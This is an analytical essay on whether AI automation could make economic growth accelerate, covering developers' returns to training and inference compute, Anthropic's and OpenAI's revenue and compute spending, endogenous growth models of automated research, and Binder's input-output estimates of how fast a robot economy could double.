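Epoch AI gives a technological reason to expect increasing returns. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. No employer could justify spending so much to train one person, who can do only one person's work. A developer can spread the cost of training over every copy it runs, and all the copies benefit when it trains a better model.

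Call the compute used for training T and the compute used for running the model (inference) I. Epoch AI makes two assumptions about the output, f(T, I), that a developer gets from them. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute. The second is that training and inference can substitute for each other:

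f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^k)

A developer that cuts training by a factor of x can keep output the same by raising inference by a factor of x^k. It might let the less-trained model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that k is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

Setting x equal to T in the second equation reduces training compute to one unit and gives f(1, I × T^k). By the first equation, this equals g(1) × I × T^k, and g(1) is a constant, so output is proportional to I × T^k. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+k), which is four when k is 1.

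Epoch AI illustrates this with four models. The table gives compute in units of 10^26 arithmetic operations and sets the output of model A to 1.

| Model | Training | Inference | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C runs on the same inference compute as A but produces twice as much, because the developer trained it for longer. Model D combines both changes, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute.

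Extra training can replace inference only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that the result still holds if the substitution works whenever the ratio of training to inference is within fixed bounds, because a developer can expand both together. But the returns cannot increase forever, because every piece of output takes some minimum amount of computation, and beyond some amount of training a model stops getting noticeably better at a given task. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns for some number of doublings, but does not say how many.

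A developer also has to sell the extra output, and Epoch AI's basic argument assumes stable prices. In the previous section's example, customers bought twice as much when the price fell by 29%, so a developer that doubled its compute and its output earned only 41% more. With k at 1, doubling compute produces four times the output. If customers keep responding in the same way, the developer has to halve its price and its revenue doubles, which raises the revenue elasticity of compute, e, from 0.5 to 1. Whether the developer accelerates or slows down then depends on whether customers are slightly more or slightly less responsive than in the example.

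OpenAI's experience shows how much of the gain can go to customers. Its compute grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, and its revenue grew tenfold. If k was 1 and training and inference compute grew equally fast, its output grew almost 290-fold, so customers paid about 1/29 as much for each unit. Competition pushes prices down because a developer cannot keep them high when its rivals have trained similar models.

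In Epoch AI's own example of acceleration, AI systems manufacture chips, and the economy uses every new chip to train better AI or make more chips. Whenever the stock of chips doubles, the training behind the AI also doubles, and the stock's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^k. This example describes the economy-wide loop and involves no customers. For a developer that has to sell its output, training once and running many copies makes acceleration easier to reach but does not guarantee it.

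### How much revenue goes back into compute

Anthropic's accounts show its revenue and compute spending, which allows a rough check on all three arguments. Parekh gives the early figures, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives those for the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* adds compute spending for 2023 and the latest quarter.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
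|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | $944 million | $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | almost $10 billion | about $0.59 |

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose almost 15-fold while compute costs rose fourfold, so each 1% increase in compute spending went with about a 1.9% increase in revenue. After adjusting for cheaper chips, e is about 1.6, which is twice the value for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025 and well within the range where growth accelerates. This is the best evidence in the accounts that a developer can accelerate on sales alone.

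In the next quarter, however, revenue rose by 47% and compute spending by about three-quarters, so each extra 1% of spending came with only about 0.7% more revenue. This single-quarter figure may be too low, since Anthropic paid for some of that compute at short notice and new capacity can take time to bring in sales. The previous year's high figure may be too high, since some of the extra revenue came from customers who might otherwise have chosen OpenAI, and better algorithms would have raised sales even on the same chips.

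Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI still relies much more on investors. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion if fourth-quarter revenue stays at September's pace.

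Both companies also commit to compute years ahead. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, more than thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount. EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

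These commitments are enormous, but Anthropic could meet them without its growth accelerating. After the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, they average about $117 billion a year through 2030. If Anthropic keeps spending 59 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it will need revenue averaging about $200 billion a year in that period. Revenue growth of around 45% a year would be enough, and Anthropic has grown faster than that in every interval since the start of 2025. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on compute growth.

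### A developer that automates its own research

A developer might also speed up AI progress without selling more. If its models can do the work of its researchers, better models produce better algorithms, which produce better models, using the chips it already has. This is the main exception to the claim that only an automated economy can accelerate. However, it is the quality of the developer's AI that accelerates, and its revenue and stock of chips may lag behind.

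Suppose that, with AI helping in the research, a developer's models began to improve twice as fast as before. This doubling could be a one-time gain from better tools or the start of a feedback loop. Further doublings, each caused by better AI, would be needed to show that it was a loop.

For some months, a developer's AI could improve faster while its revenue growth slowed, because customers need time to adopt newer models.

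A developer in this position could keep running for some time without new customers. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash and short-term investments would pay for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate. But new algorithms need testing, and testing large models takes a lot of compute. If AI researchers multiply much faster than chips do, they will have to wait for their experiments to run.

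An AI developer has to buy additional chips from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic manufactures it. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means twelve, the additional ten gigawatts will cost roughly $380 billion, more than seven times OpenAI's current annual revenue. Automated research could reduce this cost by getting more from each chip, but the developer would still need money from customers or investors to pay other companies for chips, buildings and electricity.

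## The case that full automation makes growth keep accelerating

If machines also did the work of an AI developer's suppliers, the economy as a whole could make everything the developer now has to buy. In the standard models of long-run growth, this would make growth jump, because the economy could build workers the way it builds machines. In these models, growth would then keep speeding up if research kept improving technology, even if new ideas became steadily harder to find.

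### Workers that an economy can build

Erdil and Besiroglu use a common equation for the output of a whole economy:

Y = AL^α K^(1−α)

Y is yearly output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is labor's share of income, set at 0.7. The exponents on L and K add up to 1, so doubling both L and K doubles output (constant returns to scale). Economists usually defend this with the replication argument that a firm should get twice the output if it builds an exact copy of a factory and staffs it with the same number of equally good workers.

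As long as L counts only people, investment can do little to raise it. Suppose instead that an AI worker costs c dollars and does the same work as a person. Investors then get the most output by putting 70 cents of each dollar into AI workers and 30 cents into other capital. They keep to this split as the economy grows, so K can stand for both kinds of capital together, and output becomes

Y = BK

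where B is what each unit of the combined stock produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, the stock gains sBK − dK, and its growth rate is

g = sB − d

In the hypothetical automated economy, B is 0.5, s is 0.5 and d is 0.1, which gives the 15% growth found earlier. The growth rate does not depend on K, so the economy grows at the same pace whatever its size. Automation therefore raises the growth rate once, and growth accelerates further only if something raises B.

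Trammell and Korinek point out that a jump of this kind doesn't require full automation. If machines could make more machines without human help but consumer goods still required workers, the stock of machines would grow by 15% a year, as before. Consumption would grow by about 5% a year if capital's share of income in the consumer goods sector were a third. They treat this as a special case because it holds only if machines can replace workers in making consumer goods exactly as easily as the textbook formula assumes.

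The jump can eventually happen even if AI never becomes cheaper. If somebody can build machines that do all human work at a fixed price, however high, rising wages will at some point make those machines cheaper than human workers.

### The price of an AI worker

How large the jump is depends mostly on c, because cheaper AI workers mean more output from each dollar of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate A from US figures for 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. Leaving out depreciation, they get

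g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Growth then passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

| Share of output invested | Highest cost of an AI worker for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5,600 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 30% | $27,000 |
| 40% | $41,000 |
| 50% | $56,000 |

In 2023, they put the actual cost at about $15,000. They took an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and priced that much computing on Nvidia's H100, then the leading data center chip, including electricity. At that cost, an economy would have had to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country and low for East Asia.

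That price is now out of date. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, three years of progress have cut the price to about $7,000 and the required investment to 12% of output. Chips do not last long, but even if the economy lost 30% of its capital each year, it would have to invest about 23% of output, which is still an ordinary rate.

The 2023 figure of $15,000 covered one year of computing, but c should be the price of a worker that lasts several years. This makes little difference, because buying the hardware outright would have cost about $19,000. The brain estimate matters much more. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, the high end of the range, today's cost is $70,000 and the economy would have to invest 59% of its output. Both versions also assume that AI software will get as much useful work out of each operation as a brain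 does.

The estimate also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial system that does a job such as spot welding. If one AI worker in three needed a robot at that price, the average cost per AI worker would be $40,000, with chips making up less than a fifth of it, and the required investment would be about 40% of output, even without depreciation. Mass production could make robots much less expensive, but nobody knows by how much, and Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of robots among the open questions that could change their view.

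Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss an objection to counting workers in this way. If a country's population and output both double, income per person stays the same. Adding AI workers would not add human consumers, so each person would have to consume far more, and without new technology there might be little more worth having. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its output many times over without requiring new inventions.

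### Hanson's estimate from falling computer prices

The economist Robin Hanson had found a similar jump two decades earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He started from the falling price of computers and chose his assumptions to keep growth from accelerating. In his model, doubling every input less than doubles output, and technology improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows.

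In his main example, labor has an exponent of 0.25 in the production equation, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. The price of computers halves every two years. While people do all the jobs that need intelligence, world output grows by 4.3% a year, close to its historical rate. Once machines can take those jobs, labor's 0.25 is added to the exponent for computers, raising it to 0.27, so the falling price of computers has a much larger effect on output. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

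Hanson used a trend in which computing prices fell faster than they do today. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, his formula gives growth of about 35% a year. That is still explosive, but the rate stays constant.

Hanson then tried a version in which technology improves as producers gain experience, so it improves faster in a larger economy. He chose values that reproduced the familiar growth rate, then let machines take over a very small part of human work. When labor's exponent fell from 0.25 to 0.241, output's doubling time dropped from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model had no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. No real economy is likely to be that sensitive. The values Hanson needed to match history had already put his model close to the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, so the example is better evidence that such a boundary exists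 than that a tiny amount of automation would cross it.

### What new ideas add

Only one factory at a time can use a particular machine, but every factory can use the same improved design. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can therefore double its output with the designs it already has. If it also doubles its research, it gets better designs, and output more than doubles.

Erdil and Besiroglu put this into two equations. The first gives output:

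Y = AK^β

K is again the stock of everything the economy can build, AI workers included. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when that stock grows by 1% and technology stays the same. The replication argument implies that β is 1. The second equation gives the growth rate of technology:

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

Here, I is investment in research, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much faster technology improves when research spending rises. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent φ measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances.

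For technology to improve at a steady rate g_A, research spending has to grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If spending grows at the rate g_I, this means that φg_A = λg_I, and so

g_A = (λ/φ) g_I

If people put fixed shares of output into machines and research, both kinds of investment grow at the same rate as output, g. Machines then contribute βg to the growth of output and technology contributes (λ/φ)g, for a total of (λ/φ + β)g. When the sum in brackets is exactly 1, this equals g and growth can continue at a constant rate. When the sum is more than 1, output grows faster than the inputs that produced it. The economy reinvests that extra output, the inputs speed up as well, and growth accelerates. The condition for acceleration is therefore

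λ/φ + β > 1

The best available estimate of λ/φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. Their data for the US economy imply a value of about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. At that value, growth accelerates if β is above 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

| | Doubling machines multiplies output by | Doubling research multiplies it by | Both together |
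|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human workforce (β = 0.33) | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| At the threshold (β = 0.68) | 1.60 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Full automation (β = 1) | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

When an economy can build all its inputs, β alone brings the sum to 1, so any positive contribution from research makes growth accelerate. This holds even if ideas become much harder to find. While human labor was fixed, the same research returns were not enough, because machines contributed only about a third and the sum was around 0.65. Even 0.65 is an overestimate, because people also did the research, and an economy could not double its researchers just by spending more. Rich economies kept growing partly because their populations grew and more people went into research.

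The threshold of 0.68 is also well short of full automation. If machines can replace workers as easily as the textbook formula assumes, β is capital's share of income. Growth would then begin to accelerate once that share rose from about a third to about two-thirds, provided money could buy more research as easily as more machines. Jones and Tonetti's weak links would raise this threshold, because a few tasks that only people can do might limit output long after machines took over the rest.

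### How quickly growth would speed up

Acceleration could be slow at first. The table shows an automated economy that starts by growing 15% a year. It assumes no depreciation, sets β and λ to 1, and uses the estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 18%.

| Years after automation | Growth, fixed technology | Output, fixed technology | Growth, with research | Output, with research |
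|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1 | 15% | 1 |
| 5 | 15% | 2 | 18% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 15% | 4 | 24% | 5.5 |
| 15 | 15% | 8 | 33% | 19 |
| 20 | 15% | 16 | 54% | 107 |

The two economies look almost the same for the first five years. Growth passes 30% a year after about fourteen years, and in the equations output becomes infinite after about thirty.

Growth would also accelerate, though much more gently, if technology improved at a constant rate, a case Trammell and Korinek consider. If that technology makes machines better at producing more machines, B and the growth rate before depreciation both rise at the same rate as the technology. If technology improved by 2% a year, the growth rate before depreciation would double in about 35 years.

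*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another source of acceleration. In its model, production generates data, and AI developers use the data to automate more tasks, which raises production. Combined with investment in machines, this can also lead to infinite output in a finite time, even if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the one before. This can happen even if machines and workers complement each other at the start, because the range of tasks that machines can do keeps expanding.

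The model's equations were fitted to a world without such machines, which is a reason for caution. In their favor, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this kind of model also explains the past fairly well. It accounts for the long acceleration that ended in the mid-twentieth century, when population growth slowed, and for the fact that long-run growth has never been much faster than populations can grow. They acknowledge that data on the distant past are poor, and that some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of people having ideas. If those economists are right, a huge AI workforce might add less to technology than the model implies, but it would still add to production, so growth would still jump to a faster exponential rate.

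### Why automating research is not the same as automating the economy

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which AI does all the research while production still depends on a fixed number of people. Better technology raises output in proportion, and the resources for research grow with output. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λ−φ), which rises over time only if λ/φ is above 1. The estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is about one third.

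In a fully automated economy, machines bring the sum close to 1 before ideas are added. If people still do the production, ideas alone have to bring it to 1. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating only research might not.

The case for accelerating growth is weaker for a developer that automates only its own research, because people still do most of the work of making its chips and power plants. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the same condition for this case. When AI does all the research and the improvements make AI cheaper to run, software progress accelerates only if λ/φ for software is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that lower running costs matter because they let the developer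 run more AI researchers on the same chips, as if its research population were growing. If models only became more capable and the number of researchers stayed the same, progress could not stay exponential. An automated economy could also add researchers by building more chips.

Returns to research seem to be much higher in computing than in the economy as a whole, which gives the developer an advantage. According to Trammell and Korinek, the efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which suggests a λ/φ of around 5. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen by about half each year, and the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than that progress, which puts λ/φ for software a little above 1. Both figures may be too high, because some of the progress attributed to each field's own researchers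 came from other industries.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three feedback loops using r, the number of times output doubles when total input doubles. For research, r corresponds to λ/φ. The probabilities it gives are rough guesses that ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

| Work that AI takes over | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
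|---|---|---|
| AI software | about 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4, less near physical limits | 65% |
| Chip production, using robots | above 1 | 80% |
| All of these together | the sum of the above | 90% |

Of the individual loops, chip production is the most likely to make growth accelerate, although its r may be only slightly above 1. The argument for it is also simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design pushes r above 1. For software, the outcome depends on an uncertain estimate of r, which ranges from below 1 to above it.

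Software work is the only part a single developer can automate by itself, and it is also the quickest to repeat. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the same three authors, estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months, getting better chip technology into factories and producing enough new chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. A developer could therefore go through many rounds of software improvement before a new chip factory opened.

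Even if λ/φ is too low for lasting acceleration, automated research could cause a temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. The boom might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production, after which λ/φ would no longer have to exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating.

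Partial automation in other sectors could also make up for weak returns in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which each field's discoveries help research in the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite output within six years. This suggests that a developer's research and the wider economy could accelerate together well before full automation, though the six-year timetable depends heavily on AI trends continuing.

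Research may also run into limits that more researchers cannot remove. In the usual model, fast past progress relative to research effort suggests that an explosion will follow. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that limits on how much research can run in parallel may hold back the explosion. Trammell and Korinek consider an extreme case in which additional researchers speed up progress only to a certain maximum, perhaps because some experiments have to follow others. They also suggest that research may need information that comes only from real economic activity, such as how a product performs in use. In that case, even a developer with millions of virtual researchers would depend on growth in the wider economy.

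### Would land, energy or regulation stop it?

Inputs that the economy can't accumulate, such as land, lower β. With λ/φ at 0.32, they would have to account for about 32% of all income to prevent acceleration. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5% and find no noticeable rise in it. At 5%, β would be 0.95, and the sum of β and λ/φ would be 1.27.

They also calculate that, at a 5% share, output grows 20 times as fast as technology if technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the size of the economy. Growth cannot accelerate indefinitely in that case, but technology that improved by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital earns a third of income and the workforce is fixed.

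The share of income going to natural resources might not stay so low. If machines multiplied and nothing could replace land or energy, those inputs would become scarcer and their owners would receive a growing share of total income. Growth would slow once that share was large enough, but Trammell and Korinek think growth could accelerate for a substantial period before then.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit of output still needed as much land and energy as it does now. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in seventeen and a half years. The accelerating economy in the earlier table would reach it in about twenty, when its growth has just passed 50%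 a year. On these figures, there is enough land and energy for explosive growth, but shortages of them could end it within a generation unless technology reduced how much of them production needs.

Building new capital also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay between the decision to invest and the arrival of new capital, and find that delays of a few years slow growth without preventing it. If AI workers cost $7,000 each and a fifth of output is invested, their formulas give growth of 51% a year before depreciation with no delay, 31% with an average delay of two years, and 23% with an average delay of five. Delays would also weaken any later acceleration, because when growth is fast compared with the delay, quadrupling B only about doubles the growth rate.

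Governments could try to prevent such growth by limiting large training runs, forbidding AI from doing certain jobs without human supervision, or using copyright law to restrict training data. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, partly because large data centers are easy to find and a visible AI disaster could frighten people into acting. But they argue that the rules would have to hold for decades in every major economy, even though any country that broke them would gain enormous wealth and military power. Falling costs would also make the rules harder to enforce. They cite England, which began trying in the 1780s to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers in the country and gave up in the 1840s after years of smuggling.

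The English example is less reassuring than they suggest, because England tried to stop other countries from using the machines while encouraging their use at home. A government that restricted AI within its own borders would face a different problem. Their argument about competition between countries is stronger, but it depends on at least one large economy being willing to automate almost everything.

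Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation and scarce inputs are each "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which they define as a probability of 10–33%. The obstacles are related, since AI that could get around one of them would probably help with the others. They judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not, assuming AI able to do most or all work arrives in the same period. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low, but they warn against high confidence because the forecast extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have been able to test them.

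## The case that an automated economy grows fast at a steady rate

The models in the previous section treat everything an economy can build as a single stock, so their growth rates depend on a rough estimate of how much each dollar of that stock produces. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, instead uses records of what American industries buy and own. He assumes that robots and AI take over every job but technology otherwise stays the same. In his calculation, the economy doubles about once a year, and its growth doesn't speed up.

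### Recipes for a whole economy

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminum, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of the metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

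Together, the tables list the inputs that production uses up and the equipment it needs for each product. From this, von Neumann's method calculates the self-reproduction rate, which is how fast all the industries can grow together.

### An economy of machines and energy

A hypothetical economy produces only machines and energy. Each machine can work either as a machine tool, which uses 2 units of energy to make one new machine a year, or as a generator, which produces 4 units of energy a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The table shows the first year's results for different ways of dividing 150 machines between the two uses.

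| Machine tools | Generators | Energy available | New machines | Gain after wear | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 25 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 85 | 57% |
| 75 | 75 | 300 | 75 | 60 | 40% |

With 130 machine tools, most of them stand idle for lack of energy. With 75, half the energy goes to waste. The economy grows fastest with two machine tools for every generator, because both are then fully in use. Each new machine then takes up one machine tool and half a generator for a year, or 1.5 machines in total, so the self-reproduction rate is

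g = 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57 a year

The table counts new machines only at the end of the year. If they start work as soon as they are finished, they help make more machines within the same year. A rate of 0.57 then means the economy is 76% larger after a year and doubles about every 15 months. Binder's rates work the same way.

The growth rate depends on the recipes. If every machine needs a robot operator that takes a tenth as much to build as the machine, growth falls to 0.51. If generators produce only 2 units of energy a year, it falls to 0.40. If each new machine takes six months to install, it falls to 0.44, because the resources used to build the machine are tied up for those six months before it produces anything.

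With many products, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every product. Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate g. Nothing is left over for consumption. In a connected economy, where every industry depends directly or indirectly on the others, only one mix of products satisfies this equation with a positive amount of everything, and the value of g for that mix is the self-reproduction rate.

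### Nearly 400 American industries

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solves this equation for 398 US industries, using tables for 2017, the latest available. He includes the roads, water systems and public power companies that private industry relies on. If labor cost nothing and factories kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

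Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers. He assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and, by working almost around the clock, replaces about four full-time employees. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and can do the mental work of about 130 workers if matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. With these costs, growth falls only slightly, to 0.56.

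If robots cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much compute, growth would be 0.33. In a later article, Binder calls the effect of a tenfold cost increase insignificant, but in his own figures growth falls by about 40%. The higher robot price is realistic for now, since humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binder expects mass production to make them much cheaper, because they use roughly the same kinds of parts as cars.

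Longer working hours, by contrast, greatly raise the growth rate, because most factories stand idle for part of the week. The table shows the annual growth rate for three working patterns as costs are added one at a time.

| | Present hours | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
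| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots can do maintenance quickly but equipment still has to cool and cutting tools still wear out. The bottom row uses a standard model of how people divide income between saving and consumption. Its middle figure, 0.32, means growth of 38% a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. With present working hours, the economy would grow 26% a year, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

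The mining row assumes that mines and wells need twice as much capital for each unit they produce. This is reasonable for metals. Copper ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper on average, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would need twice as much mining capital per ton of copper. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

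Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. At the costs projected for 2030, running the economy on nuclear power would reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.50, and solar power with four hours of battery storage would reduce it to 0.45. When a reader objected that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

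Binder assumes that construction delays make materials wait an average of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average wait is about half the length of a project, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones wait only briefly. Even if the average wait for buildings were two years, growth would be 0.49 before the other deductions, and at that rate the economy would double in under a year and a half.

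Growth would slow much more if several pessimistic assumptions held at once. If delays and consumption reduced growth in the solar economy by the same proportion as in the middle column of the table, it would grow by about 23% a year. With tenfold robot and compute costs as well, it would grow by about 13% a year, which would still double it in less than six years. These are rough extensions of Binder's figures, but they suggest that the conclusion that growth would be very fast depends less on favorable assumptions than the one-year doubling time does.

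### An economy of builders and machine shops

The fastest-growing mix of industries looks very different from today's economy. The table gives each industry's share of total output at today's prices.

| | Share today | Share at the fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
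| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share is 16 times as large as today. Shops, hospitals and restaurants hardly appear, because they don't help make more machines. Binder therefore argues that the growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters, as long as it can replace construction workers and machinists.

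An AI developer that reinvests its revenue spends much of it on data centers. In Binder's automated economy, data centers make up half a percent of output, and growth depends far more on how quickly builders and machine shops can expand.

### Counting goods instead of dollars

Binder measures this growth in physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. If machines can make almost anything, including more machines, the prices of goods will collapse, and a measure of the output's value will depend heavily on which year's prices it uses.

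In a hypothetical economy, people spend $50 a year on manufactured goods and $50 on services that only other people can provide. The output of goods then doubles every year for five years, to 32 times its original level, and their price falls to 1/32 of what it was. The output and price of services stay the same. At the original prices, the value of total output rises from $100 to $1,650, or by 75% a year. At the new prices, it rises from about $52 to $100, or by 14% a year. US statisticians use an average of old and new prices, which would put growth at 41% a year.

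An economist who expects moderate GDP growth and an engineer who expects factories to double every year might therefore be describing the same future. For the same reason, Binder's rates can't be compared directly with the 30% threshold for explosive growth, which usually refers to GDP. He argues that physical output is the better guide to what is at stake, because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much an economy can build. But physical output doesn't measure how much people would value having 32 times as many goods.

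### Faster growth with methods that already exist

American firms chose their production methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In a later installment of the series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it chose again from current and past methods.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. If factories run around the clock, this alone brings growth to 0.88 a year, after allowing for short construction delays. Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because for almost all of its life the economy is so large that one more machine adds little.

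Older production methods could also speed up growth. Since 1947, American industry has saved labor by using more machinery, which raises output per worker but often requires more capital per ton of steel or other product. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery. Binder finds that the self-reproduction rate of the US economy, leaving out labor costs, has more than halved over the seventy years from 1947. When he lets each of 97 comparable industries use the cheapest production method from five different years and adds the other improvements, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

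Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months. The upper part of this range rests on weak evidence. For example, the AI model Claude supplied the estimates of how far engineers could cut back each type of equipment, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support them.

He also didn't recalculate the effect of giving up fossil fuels. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, after removing the capital that serves only human workers and before counting construction delays, growth is 1.15 a year with today's energy sources but only 0.48 if the economy runs on today's solar panels. A doubling time of four to eight months therefore depends on either burning fossil fuels or developing better clean energy.

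### Where the first robots would come from

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, also estimates how fast robots could build more robots. Binder lists its estimate among several that agree with a doubling time of about a year under full automation. Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources won't be a bottleneck, since economies have so far overcome shortages through greater efficiency, substitutes and better mining. The agreement lends some support to both estimates, but both assume that machines have already replaced human workers.

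In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the earlier period when people still build the robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't expect this pace to be a reliable guide to future growth, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

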